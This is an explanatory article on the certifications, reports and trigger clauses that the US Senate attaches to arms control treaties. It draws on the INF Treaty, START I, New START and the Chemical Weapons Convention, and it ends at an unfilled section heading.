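# Compliance certifications and reports required by US Senate resolutions of ratification

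## What is a compliance condition?

A compliance condition is a requirement that the US Senate attaches to its consent to an arms control treaty. It obliges the president to certify, report or consult about whether the United States can monitor the treaty and whether the other parties obey it. The Senate votes on a treaty once, but the treaty may last for decades, during which the executive branch runs the satellites, sends the inspectors and decides what to call a violation. Compliance conditions entitle senators to information the executive gathers and, in some cases, give them a say in the response to a violation.

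Most of the examples come from four treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it 93-5 in May 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*). The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) capped each side's long-range nuclear forces at 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) records a 93-6 vote in favour. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which many countries have joined, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Senate approved it 74-26 in April 1997. New START, the 2010 successor to START I, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, and the Senate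 approved it 71-26 that December.

### From signature to ratification

The president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties, as Rynearson explains in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. The president cannot ratify a treaty without that consent, but may decline to ratify it after receiving consent. Rynearson, who spent years drafting conditions at senators' request, finds the power to attach them in the same clause. He reasons that because the Senate may withhold consent for any reason, it may also set the terms on which it will consent.

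The process begins when American diplomats sign a text and the president submits it to the Senate. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that the package must include a formal assessment of verification signed by the Secretary of State, and that the intelligence agencies will probably add their own assessment of how well they can monitor the treaty. The Committee on Foreign Relations then holds hearings. It can send the treaty to the full Senate with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none, or it can take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse at the end of a two-year Congress but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, stays available until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to send it back.

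The Senate puts conditions in the resolution of ratification, the text on which it takes its final vote. The committee usually writes proposed conditions into the draft resolution, and senators can offer more on the floor. Adding a condition takes a simple majority of those voting, but approving the resolution takes two-thirds.

That gap gives doubtful senators considerable leverage. Seven switched votes would have defeated New START, and eight would have defeated the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a president has reason to accept a reporting duty if it wins over a few of them. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, an analysis for the Heritage Foundation, describes conditions as what the Senate demands in return for its consent. Administrations negotiate over these demands. The resolution for the Chemical Weapons Convention had 28 conditions, and Clinton (1997), in *Message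 to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that his officials and the Senate had spent several months preparing it together.

The Senate does not automatically add compliance conditions when it approves a treaty. In March 2003 it voted 95-0 to approve the Moscow Treaty, a short US-Russian agreement on nuclear reductions. Before the final vote, it voted 50-45 to reject an amendment that would have required annual reports on compliance, according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute.

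After the vote, the resolution goes to the president. If the president accepts its terms, the State Department prepares an instrument of ratification, a formal document containing most or all of the resolution. The countries exchange instruments if the treaty is between two of them, or deposit them with an agreed body, often an international organisation, if there are more. A president who objects to the conditions can decline to ratify the treaty. Ericson cites William Howard Taft, who refused to ratify an arbitration agreement because of what the Senate had attached to it.

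Many compliance conditions require the president to certify something between the Senate's vote and the exchange or deposit of the instruments of ratification. This interval can be very short. The Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, and in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, dated the next day, Clinton (1997) wrote "I hereby certify" and went through the required statements condition by condition.

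### Conditions, understandings and declarations

The New START resolution, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), sorts the Senate's additions into three lists. The 14 conditions "shall be binding upon the President". The three understandings state how the United States reads the treaty, and they had to be included in the instrument of ratification so that Russia would receive them. The 12 declarations express the Senate's intent.

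Missile defence appears in all three lists, with a different effect in each. Condition 14 required the president to certify that continued development and deployment of missile defences was US policy, and to tell Russia so when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification. An understanding put Russia on notice that the United States read the treaty as placing no limits on missile defences beyond one narrow ban on converting launchers. In a declaration, the Senate said that it expected briefings on the subject at least twice a year, but this did not oblige the executive to provide them.

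Lawyers have long disagreed about how much these labels matter. Ericson thought a provision's name mattered far less than clarity about whom it binds. He preferred a scheme that the Foreign Relations Committee devised in 1979 for SALT II, an earlier nuclear treaty that never reached a Senate vote. The committee dropped the traditional names and sorted provisions only by whether the Soviet Union had to do nothing about them, receive them, or expressly agree to them. Compliance conditions mostly belong in the first group, because they govern dealings between the president and Congress and don't change the other country's obligations.

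The Senate has not used its own categories very consistently. In the New START resolution, the request for at least four briefings a year on compliance is a declaration. In the Chemical Weapons Convention resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997), an almost identical request is in condition 10, under a heading that makes everything below it binding. Both resolutions say the Senate "expects" the executive branch to offer briefings. Anyone working out what a president must do therefore has to read the verb as well as the heading. A condition can also be too remote from its treaty to have legal force. Ericson's example is an order to build a bridge across the Potomac before ratifying the INF Treaty.

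### Five types of compliance condition

Compliance conditions differ in when they apply and what they require. Most fall into one of five types, but a single numbered condition may combine several.

- A certification before entry into force is a formal statement by the president that a specified fact is true, which Congress must have before the treaty takes effect. Under New START's condition 2, the president had to certify that US national technical means (satellites and other tools that work from outside the other country's territory), together with the treaty's inspections, were sufficient for effective monitoring of Russian compliance.
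- A recurring certification is the same kind of statement at fixed intervals. Condition 2 required the president to repeat that judgement every year, since a monitoring capability that exists at ratification can decline later.
- A recurring report gives Congress an account instead of a yes. Condition 10 of the Chemical Weapons Convention resolution calls for one each January, covering the countries that US intelligence watches most closely, any doubts about their conduct and what the United States has done about them.
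- A trigger clause obliges the president to take listed steps once the president has made a specified finding. Under New START's condition 1, a finding that Russia had violated the treaty so as to threaten US security would oblige the president to consult the Senate, seek an urgent high-level meeting with Russia and report on whether to stay in the treaty.
- A duty to seek a Senate resolution goes a step further. Under condition 13 of the Chemical Weapons Convention resolution, if a violation continues for more than a year after the president's finding, the president must consult the Senate in order to obtain "a resolution of support for continued adherence".

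A certification puts more pressure on a president than a report does, because a president can report whatever the facts are but cannot honestly certify a fact while doubting it. The Senate sometimes eases this pressure. New START's annual report had to contain a certification that Russia was in compliance "or a detailed discussion of any noncompliance", so the president could meet the requirement even if Russia was not complying.

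Trigger clauses have a different weakness because the president decides whether they take effect. The New START clause begins "If the President determines" and covers only violations serious enough to threaten national security. None of the five types of condition ends a treaty by itself. Even the duty to seek a resolution only requires consultation, and condition 13 contains no provision for what happens if the Senate refuses its support.

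### Monitoring, verification and compliance

New START's condition 2 concerns monitoring and its condition 10 concerns compliance, two terms that are easily confused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), monitoring is the collection of information, such as satellite images, radar tracks, signals from missile tests and inspectors' notes. Analysts sort this material and compare sources, and officials then judge whether the evidence fits the treaty's terms. The report calls this last step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process" because the evidence will nearly always contain gaps and the treaty's wording may be unclear. Verification includes both this judgement and the work leading up to it. Compliance refers to what officials are judging, which is whether the other party is in fact keeping its obligations.

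A president could truthfully certify that monitoring is effective and report a violation in the same month, because good monitoring uncovers violations. And a country may well be complying even when monitoring is too limited to confirm it.

START I shows how much judgments about monitoring and verification can differ. In *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1992) told senators that US intelligence would have less than high confidence in several areas, including mobile missiles in storage and the number of warheads on some missiles. Administration officials still called the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable". They reasoned that Russia, in economic and political disorder, had neither the means nor the motive to cheat, and that whatever the agencies might miss had little military significance. The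 committee largely accepted this, but noted that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still existed.

"Effectively verifiable" was by then a term of art. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF negotiations opened, gave the standard definition at the Senate hearings on that treaty. He said that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reproduces the definition from a Senate report.

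The definition does not require the United States to detect every violation. Nitze had explained why in a December 1987 speech, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might well manage to hide an INF missile somewhere on its territory. But he argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and that missiles without any testing, trained troops or bases would not be a militarily significant force.

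At the START I hearings in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations", even where these posed no immediate danger to the United States. His addition restored a stricter element that Nitze's definition had left out. In the 1970s, American officials had called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and introduced "effective" verification as a stricter test. It reasoned that a country that broke small rules at will could do political damage without any military gain. Yet Nitze's wording for the INF Treaty was close to the old standard, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards seemed much alike in ratification testimony.

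Both versions leave the executive to decide how large a violation must be to count as militarily significant. In 1992, the intelligence committee pressed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on how many secretly deployed missiles would matter, and the Chiefs declined to give a number. A president who certifies that the United States can detect significant violations in time may therefore be applying an unwritten threshold.

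### The annual report that a statute requires

An ordinary law, separate from any treaty's conditions, requires the executive to report to Congress every year on compliance with all arms control agreements. Congress added this requirement to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act in 1985 as section 52. In 1994 it replaced that section with the present version, now section 403 of the Act (22 U.S.C. § 2593a).

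The president must submit the report by 15 April. The Secretary of State prepares it in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the head of the intelligence community must concur. It covers the conduct of both the United States and other countries. For each agreement that raises a compliance question, the report must describe the issue, the efforts to resolve it, any damage to American security and possible remedies. Later reports must keep discussing the question until the executive has resolved it and told Congress how. The main text must be unclassified, but it may have classified annexes.

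This statutory requirement is in some respects stronger than a condition. It covers every agreement, including the Moscow Treaty, for which the Senate had voted down the amendment on annual compliance reports. Its reports go to committees of both chambers, whereas many of New START's reports went to the Senate alone. Congress can also amend a statute when the executive falls short, but it cannot easily amend a resolution of ratification after the president has ratified the treaty. Congress amended this statute in 2015, so that if the president misses the April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must now send Congress a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June.

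In its annual compliance report of July 2014, published three months late, the State Department announced that it had determined Russia was violating the INF Treaty by possessing, producing or flight-testing a banned cruise missile. That December Congress passed a law giving the president 90 days to report on whether the violation was a material breach and whether the United States should remain in the treaty if the violation continued. The law also required briefings every six months until Russia returned to compliance. A trigger clause would have required much the same steps, but Congress imposed them by statute, 26 years after the Senate consented to the treaty.

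## What did the Senate ask for on the INF Treaty and START I, and what did it get?

The Senate attached few compliance requirements to the INF Treaty when it approved it on 27 May 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow* reported only one major change to the resolution of ratification, a condition that barred later administrations from changing the American interpretation of the treaty without the Senate's approval. Senators also voted 94-4 to ask presidents to consult them on further arms talks, a weakened request from Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who led the opposition. Neither addition required the president to certify that the United States could monitor the treaty or to report on whether the Soviet Union was obeying it.

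The Senate seldom used declarations and understandings before the mid-1980s, and it began attaching large numbers of conditions only with the INF Treaty and its successors, according to *Arms Control Ratification*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf, 2015). Senators in 1988 also had other ways to learn about Soviet conduct. The 1985 statute already required an annual compliance report, and senators had questioned the administration at length before voting. In a letter to the Senate of 10 June 1988, President Reagan counted more than 70 formal hearings, written answers to over 1,300 questions, and access to 31 bound volumes of negotiating records (Reagan Library, 1988).

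Critics had warned that American satellites could not easily detect significant Soviet violations. After 21 days of hearings, the Foreign Relations Committee concluded that this fear was "probably" unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*.

### Fixing the treaty's meaning

The condition on interpretation arose from a dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed to prevent a race to build nationwide missile defences. For thirteen years American officials had read the treaty as banning the development and testing of space-based and other mobile defences. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the ban did not cover systems using new technologies, which Reagan wanted for his Strategic Defense Initiative.

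Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the new reading. He first argued that the classified negotiating record and officials' 1972 statements to the Senate supported it. When senators showed that the 1972 testimony supported the earlier reading, he argued instead that a president could legally disregard much of what the executive had told the Senate to win its consent. *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, gives a detailed but hardly neutral account of the episode. Biden, then a senator, sponsored the condition that countered Sofaer's claim, and Ritch worked on the dispute as a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee's staff.

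The Senate required the United States to interpret the INF Treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented to ratification. That understanding was based first on the text of the treaty and the resolution, and second on what the president and his representatives authoritatively told the Senate about the text's meaning. The United States could not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress enacted a statute. Any question on which the president and the Senate had no common understanding was to be settled under US law.

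Majority Leader Robert Byrd offered the final wording on 26 May in place of the committee's version. Biden and Ritch call the changes minor. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*, described them as a compromise that replaced stronger language. The Senate adopted Byrd's amendment 72-27, with 20 Republicans in favour. Byrd told his colleagues that the question mattered more than the treaty.

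The condition affects every finding of a violation, although it does not mention violations. Officials find violations by comparing what a country did with what the treaty requires, so a president who is free to reinterpret the treaty can change the finding without any new evidence. Under Sofaer's reading of the ABM Treaty, American and Soviet tests of space-based defences would no longer have been violations. A president who wanted to leave a treaty could instead read a new prohibition into it and then accuse the other side of breaking it. The INF condition bars both kinds of reinterpretation unless the Senate or Congress agrees.

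The condition on interpreting the treaty binds only the United States. Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained that the Senate was creating a "doctrine of two treaties", one negotiated by the president with a foreign power and another with the Senate. Senator Pete Wilson of California proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it bound the Soviet Union equally. Byrd thought this would cancel the condition, and the Senate narrowly set Wilson's proposal aside, 53-45. Reagan raised a similar objection in his June letter and denied that a condition could alter the president's constitutional powers.

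Specter and Wilson were right that the condition has a limit. It can keep a president's accusations consistent with what the Senate was told, but it cannot make Moscow accept them. A Soviet official answering an American accusation would cite the treaty's text and the negotiations, not testimony given to a Senate committee with no Soviet negotiator present.

The Senate kept citing the condition long after the ABM dispute. A resolution of ratification in the Congressional Record (1998) cites the INF resolution of 27 May 1988 and condition 8 of a 1997 resolution on conventional forces in Europe. By then the executive had also used the condition, in a Justice Department memorandum quoted in a congressional record on govinfo, the government's document archive. In it, Acting Assistant Attorney General Christopher Schroeder noted that the condition allows a treaty's meaning to be changed by either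 a new treaty or a statute. He took this to support the view that Congress could authorise the president to modify an arms control treaty substantially by executive agreement. The condition was written to protect the Senate's role, but he used it to support a route that needs only ordinary majorities instead of the Senate's two-thirds vote.

### The dispute over missile canisters

Before the floor debate began, senators got one substantial improvement in how the United States would check Soviet compliance. In the spring of 1988 American and Soviet officials disagreed about how US inspectors could examine the canisters in which missiles left Soviet factories. The treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, but it allowed a larger intercontinental missile. Americans worried that the Soviet Union could use the larger missile's canisters to ship SS-20s out of a factory.

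The dispute broke out just before the full Senate was due to debate the treaty, and Senate leaders postponed the debate. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze spent much of their last meeting before the Moscow summit on inspection procedures. They agreed in Geneva that American inspectors could X-ray the larger canisters. *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate on INF Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Byrd let the debate go ahead only after the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees had recommended it in writing. Shultz told senators, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100% verification", but said the treaty's successive layers of procedures were enough for effective verification.

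Senators gave themselves much of the credit. One recalled in the Congressional Record (1988) for 6 June that when the Senate raised important questions, American experts returned to the negotiating table "to do the work that had been left ..." Byrd, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1988), thought the Senate had closed every loophole it knew about.

The Senate had leverage because it could delay the treaty. Reagan wanted to exchange instruments of ratification with Mikhail Gorbachev at the summit that opened on 29 May, and a delay of a few weeks would have disrupted that plan. A threat to vote the treaty down would not have been credible, because it was already certain to pass. The Senate obtained a clearer right for inspectors to look inside a canister, which a demand for annual reports could not have given them.

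### The certifications that the Senate refused to require

Once the debate opened, conservative Republicans tried to delay the treaty until the president had made certain certifications. The main attempt was an amendment by Senator Steve Symms of Idaho, which would have postponed the treaty's implementation until the president certified that the Soviet Union was complying with earlier agreements. Hackett's *Executive Calendar* (1988), the Senate's agenda for 20 May, scheduled five separate votes on the amendment. Voteview (1988), a database of congressional roll calls, gives the results below, along with those for related proposals by Helms and Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming. Tabling an amendment kills it without a direct vote.

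| Proposal | Sponsor and date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the president certifies Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty | Symms, 20 May | Tabled 85-11 | Voteview |
| Wait for the same certification on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty | Symms, 20 May | Tabled 87-10 | Voteview |
| Wait for the same certification on the treaties against biological and chemical warfare | Symms, 20 May | Tabled 86-11 | Voteview |
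| Wait for the same certification on SALT II | Symms, 20 May | Tabled 89-8 | Voteview |
| Delay the exchange of instruments until the president certifies that Soviet data on SS-20s are accurate | Helms, 23 May | Tabled 81-13 | Voteview |
| Ban missile stages that look like, or could replace, those of a banned missile | Wallop, 23 May | Tabled 68-26 | Voteview |
| Allow withdrawal if either side gives false or misleading information | Helms, 25 May | Rejected 9-89 | Voteview |

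Some of the certifications Symms wanted would have been nearly impossible to make. No president could easily have certified Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty, because the Soviet Union was building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the United States later listed as a clear violation. Symms also wanted the president to certify Soviet compliance with SALT II. Biden and Ritch recall that the Reagan administration had denounced that unratified treaty and deliberately exceeded its limits.

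Each of these demands also tied the INF Treaty to Soviet behaviour under another agreement. A senator could believe every charge against Moscow and still see no reason to leave SS-20 missiles deployed because of a dispute over a radar.

Helms's demand about SS-20 data was more relevant, since it concerned the treaty before the Senate. He noted that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and argued that the Soviet Union could have hidden hundreds of them. But a president can certify a foreign government's figures only if his own agencies can check them. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined START I four years later, the Director of Central Intelligence told it that the agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" Soviet data on the total number of long-range missiles that were not on launchers. An honest president would probably have been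 unable to meet Helms's requirement and ratify the treaty, even if the Soviet Union had behaved well.

Wallop did best of the three, perhaps because his amendment addressed the same worry as the canister dispute, that cheating would be easier to hide if a permitted missile resembled a banned one. But his amendment would have changed the treaty's text, and any such change would have sent American negotiators back to Moscow. The Los Angeles Times, in *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*, counted ten unsuccessful attempts to amend the agreement, none with more than 26 votes.

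The Senate was more willing to ask questions that a president could answer either way than to adopt wording like Symms's, under which an unfavorable answer would have blocked the treaty. In November 1991 it approved a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe and gave the president 30 days to certify "whether or not the Soviet Union is in violation or probable violation" of it. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Prints 106-71*, a study of the Senate's part in treaty-making, cites this as an example of a one-time requirement.

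### START I's Condition Seven

The Senate asked for something more ambitious when it approved START I on 1 October 1992. The resolution had eight conditions and four declarations. Condition Seven gave the president 180 days to submit an "updated and expanded compliance report", in classified and unclassified versions, covering five agreements: the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, SALT II, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I itself. The report had to contain:

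- a list and discussion of violations and probable violations, and how each issue was finally resolved;
- a list and discussion of actions that complied with the agreements;
- a comparison of the military significance of the two.

The second and third items were new. The annual report listed problems, and someone who read nothing else might conclude that the Soviet Union had done little but cheat. The Foreign Relations Committee wanted a record of compliance as well as problems. In its report on START I, it asked for the numbers and types of silos, missiles and launchers that the Soviet Union had eliminated, and for how many inspections and notifications had gone smoothly and how many had run into difficulty. Because the Soviet Union no longer existed, the committee thought this might be the last such report on it.

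Hafemeister, a physicist, was one of the two majority staff members who handled arms control treaties for the committee between 1990 and 1992. He recalls a running argument between people who believed treaties made the other side more predictable and people, led by Helms, who expected massive Soviet cheating. The staff wanted the executive branch to settle it with a serious analysis.

Condition Seven called for a comparison of military significance, which was hard to make partly because the executive branch had no agreed way to measure it. The intelligence committee had failed to get a number from the Joint Chiefs. It would have preferred the Chiefs to define the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before intelligence analysts wrote their scenarios of how Russia might cheat. Condition Seven neither provided a definition nor required the president to provide one.

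### The reply

The 180-day deadline fell at the end of March 1993, after Bill Clinton had replaced George H. W. Bush as president. The report is dated March, but Clinton sent it to Congress on 13 May, about six weeks late. Hafemeister, who later published an audit of it, counted 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the net assessment. The INF Treaty got about four pages on violations and a fifth of a page each on compliance and the comparison.

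The report listed six INF violations, all procedural:

- The Soviet Union moved missiles on their launchers between sites, although the treaty allowed missiles to sit on launchers only at repair or elimination facilities. It had notified the United States of nearly 200 such trips, and it changed its practice after talks in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes.
- Its declared data contained errors in the summer of 1988, which it corrected.
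- It moved training launchers without notice. The two sides disagreed about whether the treaty required notice, and the Soviet Union later agreed to give it.
- Two SS-12 missiles that should have been gone turned up at a base at Saryozek.
- Crews briefly parked SS-20s and launchers just outside two sites where the Soviet Union destroyed missiles by launching them. The parties redrew the boundaries of the sites.
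- For ten days in March 1990 Soviet officials refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. They objected to the American procedures, and the United States modified them.

The last item concerned the kind of inspection that Shultz and Shevardnadze had argued over in Geneva. Written procedures had not ended the argument, but they meant that technicians could resolve it in ten days. Hafemeister attributes most of the list to Soviet sloppiness and honest disagreement over a complicated treaty. He adds that this experience is one reason START I grew to 280 pages.

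### The SS-23 missiles

One INF issue was more serious. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Until then the United States had not known that any SS-23s were in Eastern Europe. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria together had 72, none of which the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 others.

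Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force and that none of the three countries was a party to it. The treaty's wording gave this defence some support, because Article I obliged each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and these now belonged to other countries. The United States read several articles together and concluded that a party could not transfer any missiles after signing, since it had to destroy all its missiles and could make no more for any purpose. But the treaty entered into force nearly six months after it was signed, and Moscow did not specify in its statement whether it had transferred the missiles before or after signing.

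In the end the United States made a narrower charge. A supplementary report to Congress in September 1991 found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith by hiding what amounted to a programme of cooperation with its allies. It also found that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty's elimination rules. That second finding rested on a failure to destroy, in the required way, re-entry vehicles released from those programmes. (A re-entry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere.)

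The interpretation condition helped little here. The Foreign Relations Committee found that American negotiators had never asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and operated jointly with the United States. The president and the Senate probably could not have shared an understanding of a subject that the executive had not raised with Moscow. The certification that Helms wanted would have missed the case too, because it covered only SS-20s.

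The finding did not delay START I either. When Senator Larry Pressler asked what would happen to the SS-23s, the administration answered that the German, Czech and Slovak governments had promised to destroy theirs, while Bulgaria had made conflicting statements. The administration said it would keep pressing for the missiles' destruction but saw no reason to postpone the benefits of a larger treaty.

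### Was the report a failure?

Hafemeister calls the 1993 report poor scholarship, and he is persuasive about its omissions. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 825 launchers and 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads. The United States had removed 856 warheads. The committee had already published the Soviet figures by type of missile, but the executive's report said only that the Soviet Union had eliminated all its declared items under strict verification. Apart from some remarks about the SS-23s, the report's comparison of military significance was a single sentence saying that the treaty's achievements had, on balance, "strengthened western security."

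The page counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Even a good report would have given more space to disputed violations than to destroyed missiles, because a violation takes paragraphs to explain and a full tally of destroyed missiles fits in a short table. The report's defect was that it had no such table and no estimate of what either the destroyed missiles or the 72 undeclared ones could have done in a war.

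Hafemeister thinks the officials who wrote the report were unwilling to say anything favourable about arms control. He had helped to commission it, and he believes that the INF Treaty was necessary to end the Cold War peacefully, so he had a firm idea of what the report should have concluded. *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Soviet Treaty Compliance* (Clinton, 1993) suggests another explanation. It says that the judgements came from compliance reports that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already sent to Congress. Those earlier reports were about violations, so a report based on them would be too.

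Clinton's letter also describes a narrower task than the Senate had set. He wrote that the report covered violations, probable violations and their resolution, which is almost word for word the first of Condition Seven's three items, and did not mention the other two. He left out the states that had succeeded the Soviet Union, saying they had shown a much better attitude to their obligations. The committee had asked for those states by name, and for counts of eliminated weapons and inspections, but only in its own report, which did not bind the president. Condition Seven did bind him, but it set no minimum content for the "listing and discussion" of compliant acts or the "comparison" it required.

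## What must presidents certify under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Senate's 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the executive far less discretion than START I's Condition Seven had. It specifies what each report must contain, who must write it and which committees must receive it. For some certifications, it also sets a financial penalty if the president cannot make them. The conditions are almost as long as the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

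The administration accepted these requirements because it needed Republican votes and was short of time. In the debate transcript on govinfo, Majority Leader Trent Lott recalled that the Senate had planned to vote in September 1996, but Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked him to cancel the vote. Lott thought the treaty would have lost. It was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and a country that joined late would have no seat on the governing council for at least a year. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted in favour. The treaty needed at least 22 Republican votes to reach two-thirds.

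The convention requires each party to declare its chemical weapons and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors routinely visit declared sites. A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. But many of the chemicals and much of the equipment also have commercial uses. In an August 1993 estimate, American intelligence agencies called their ability to monitor the convention "severely limited" and expected it to stay so for the rest of the decade. They also said a determined country could use the convention's delays and access rules to hide a small programme from challenge inspectors. The White House declassified both judgements in September 1996, at Lott's request.

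### Condition 10: a yearly judgement on each country

Condition 10 begins by declaring that the convention serves American interests only if every party is in strict compliance, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". Taken literally, this means that after a single violation by any party, the convention would no longer serve American interests. The declaration requires no action, so its practical effect is to stop officials from judging other countries by their attitude, as Clinton had done with the Soviet Union's successor states in 1993.

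Russia was the obvious case. In a May 1995 estimate, intelligence analysts noted that President Boris Yeltsin had publicly endorsed chemical disarmament, but they thought he might not know the extent of Russia's continuing chemical weapons work, might be unable to stop it, or might approve of it.

At least four briefings a year follow the declaration. Before an OPCW meeting, officials must describe any compliance issue the United States plans to raise there. They have 30 days after the meeting to describe any issue that was raised, and 30 days after a presidential finding of noncompliance to describe that finding. The advance notice is the most useful part because it lets senators object before American diplomats have committed themselves.

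The main requirement is a report from the president every 1 January, in classified and unclassified versions. The president works from the Monitoring Strategy, a document in which the intelligence agencies set their priorities for tracking the spread of weapons of mass destruction. For the countries in it, the president must:

1. certify, country by country, those "determined to be in compliance";
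2. identify and assess every compliance issue for each of the others;
3. describe what the United States has done to start challenge inspections, draw public attention to the activity and arrange an urgent high-level meeting;
4. determine the military significance and wider security risks of each issue;
5. assess how the country responded.

Lott told the Senate that condition 10 shifted the burden of proof for the first time in arms control, because the administration would have to certify compliance. In his view, the arms control bureaucracy had refused to find clear evidence of violations. He was right that the design is new. Officials can leave an awkward country out of an ordinary list of violations, but under condition 10 they must either certify that each country in the Monitoring Strategy is complying or explain what is wrong.

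The Senate did not specify who determines that a country is complying, or how sure that person must be. It also provided no category for countries about which the agencies know too little to certify or accuse, although limited monitoring made many such cases likely.

If the agencies remove a country from the Monitoring Strategy, the president must also keep reporting on it until it has been certified two years in a row. If an intelligence official has publicly identified a country as having or seeking chemical weapons, any certification that it complies must be unclassified.

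The Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the intelligence community, must send Congress a separate report on the same date. It covers each country's chemical weapons activity, new agents outside the convention's lists, trade in relevant chemicals and the activities of terrorist groups. It must also assess the data other countries have declared to the OPCW and give the agencies' level of confidence in "each specific monitoring task". A classified annex for the two intelligence committees lists the money and other resources spent on monitoring.

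Senators who receive both reports can compare them. If the president certifies that a country is complying but the director has little confidence that the agencies would detect a secret factory there, the certification means only that the agencies have found no violation.

### Condition 13: what follows a finding

Condition 13 applies when the president determines that "persuasive information exists" that a party is keeping the ability to produce chemical weapons or restart production, is developing new chemical agents, or is violating the convention in some other way that threatens American national security. The Arms Control Association reads the national security threat as a requirement for all three. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the first two count whether or not they threaten the United States.

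Once the president has made the finding, the president must:

1. consult the Senate and promptly send it a report on the effect of the other country's actions;
2. urgently seek a challenge inspection;
3. urgently seek or encourage a meeting at the highest diplomatic level to bring the country back into compliance;
4. impose whatever sanctions American law requires;
5. urgently seek sanctions from the UN Security Council, "if noncompliance has been determined";
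6. consult the Senate again if the violation lasts more than a year after the finding, in order to obtain a resolution supporting continued membership.

The fifth step has a higher threshold than the others. The president needs only persuasive information to seek an inspection, but needs a determination of noncompliance before going to the Security Council. The Senate described the inspection's purpose as "demonstrating to the international community the act of noncompliance". This wording seems to assume that a violation has occurred, although one would expect the inspection to settle that question. The intelligence agencies had warned that a careful cheater could defeat such an inspection. If inspectors found nothing, the president would have the same intelligence as before and a weaker public case.

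Several steps also depend on other governments. A president can seek a meeting without getting one, and Russia or China can veto sanctions in the Security Council. The sanctions in the fourth step would have been compulsory anyway.

An exemption applies if a step would interfere with the protection of intelligence sources and methods. The president can then report this to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, with a written explanation, within 15 days of making that determination. This could matter in a serious case, because the best evidence of a hidden programme may come from a source that the agencies cannot risk exposing. American officials later found Russia and Syria, among others, in violation, and the United States remained a party.

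### Protecting American secrets, companies and courts

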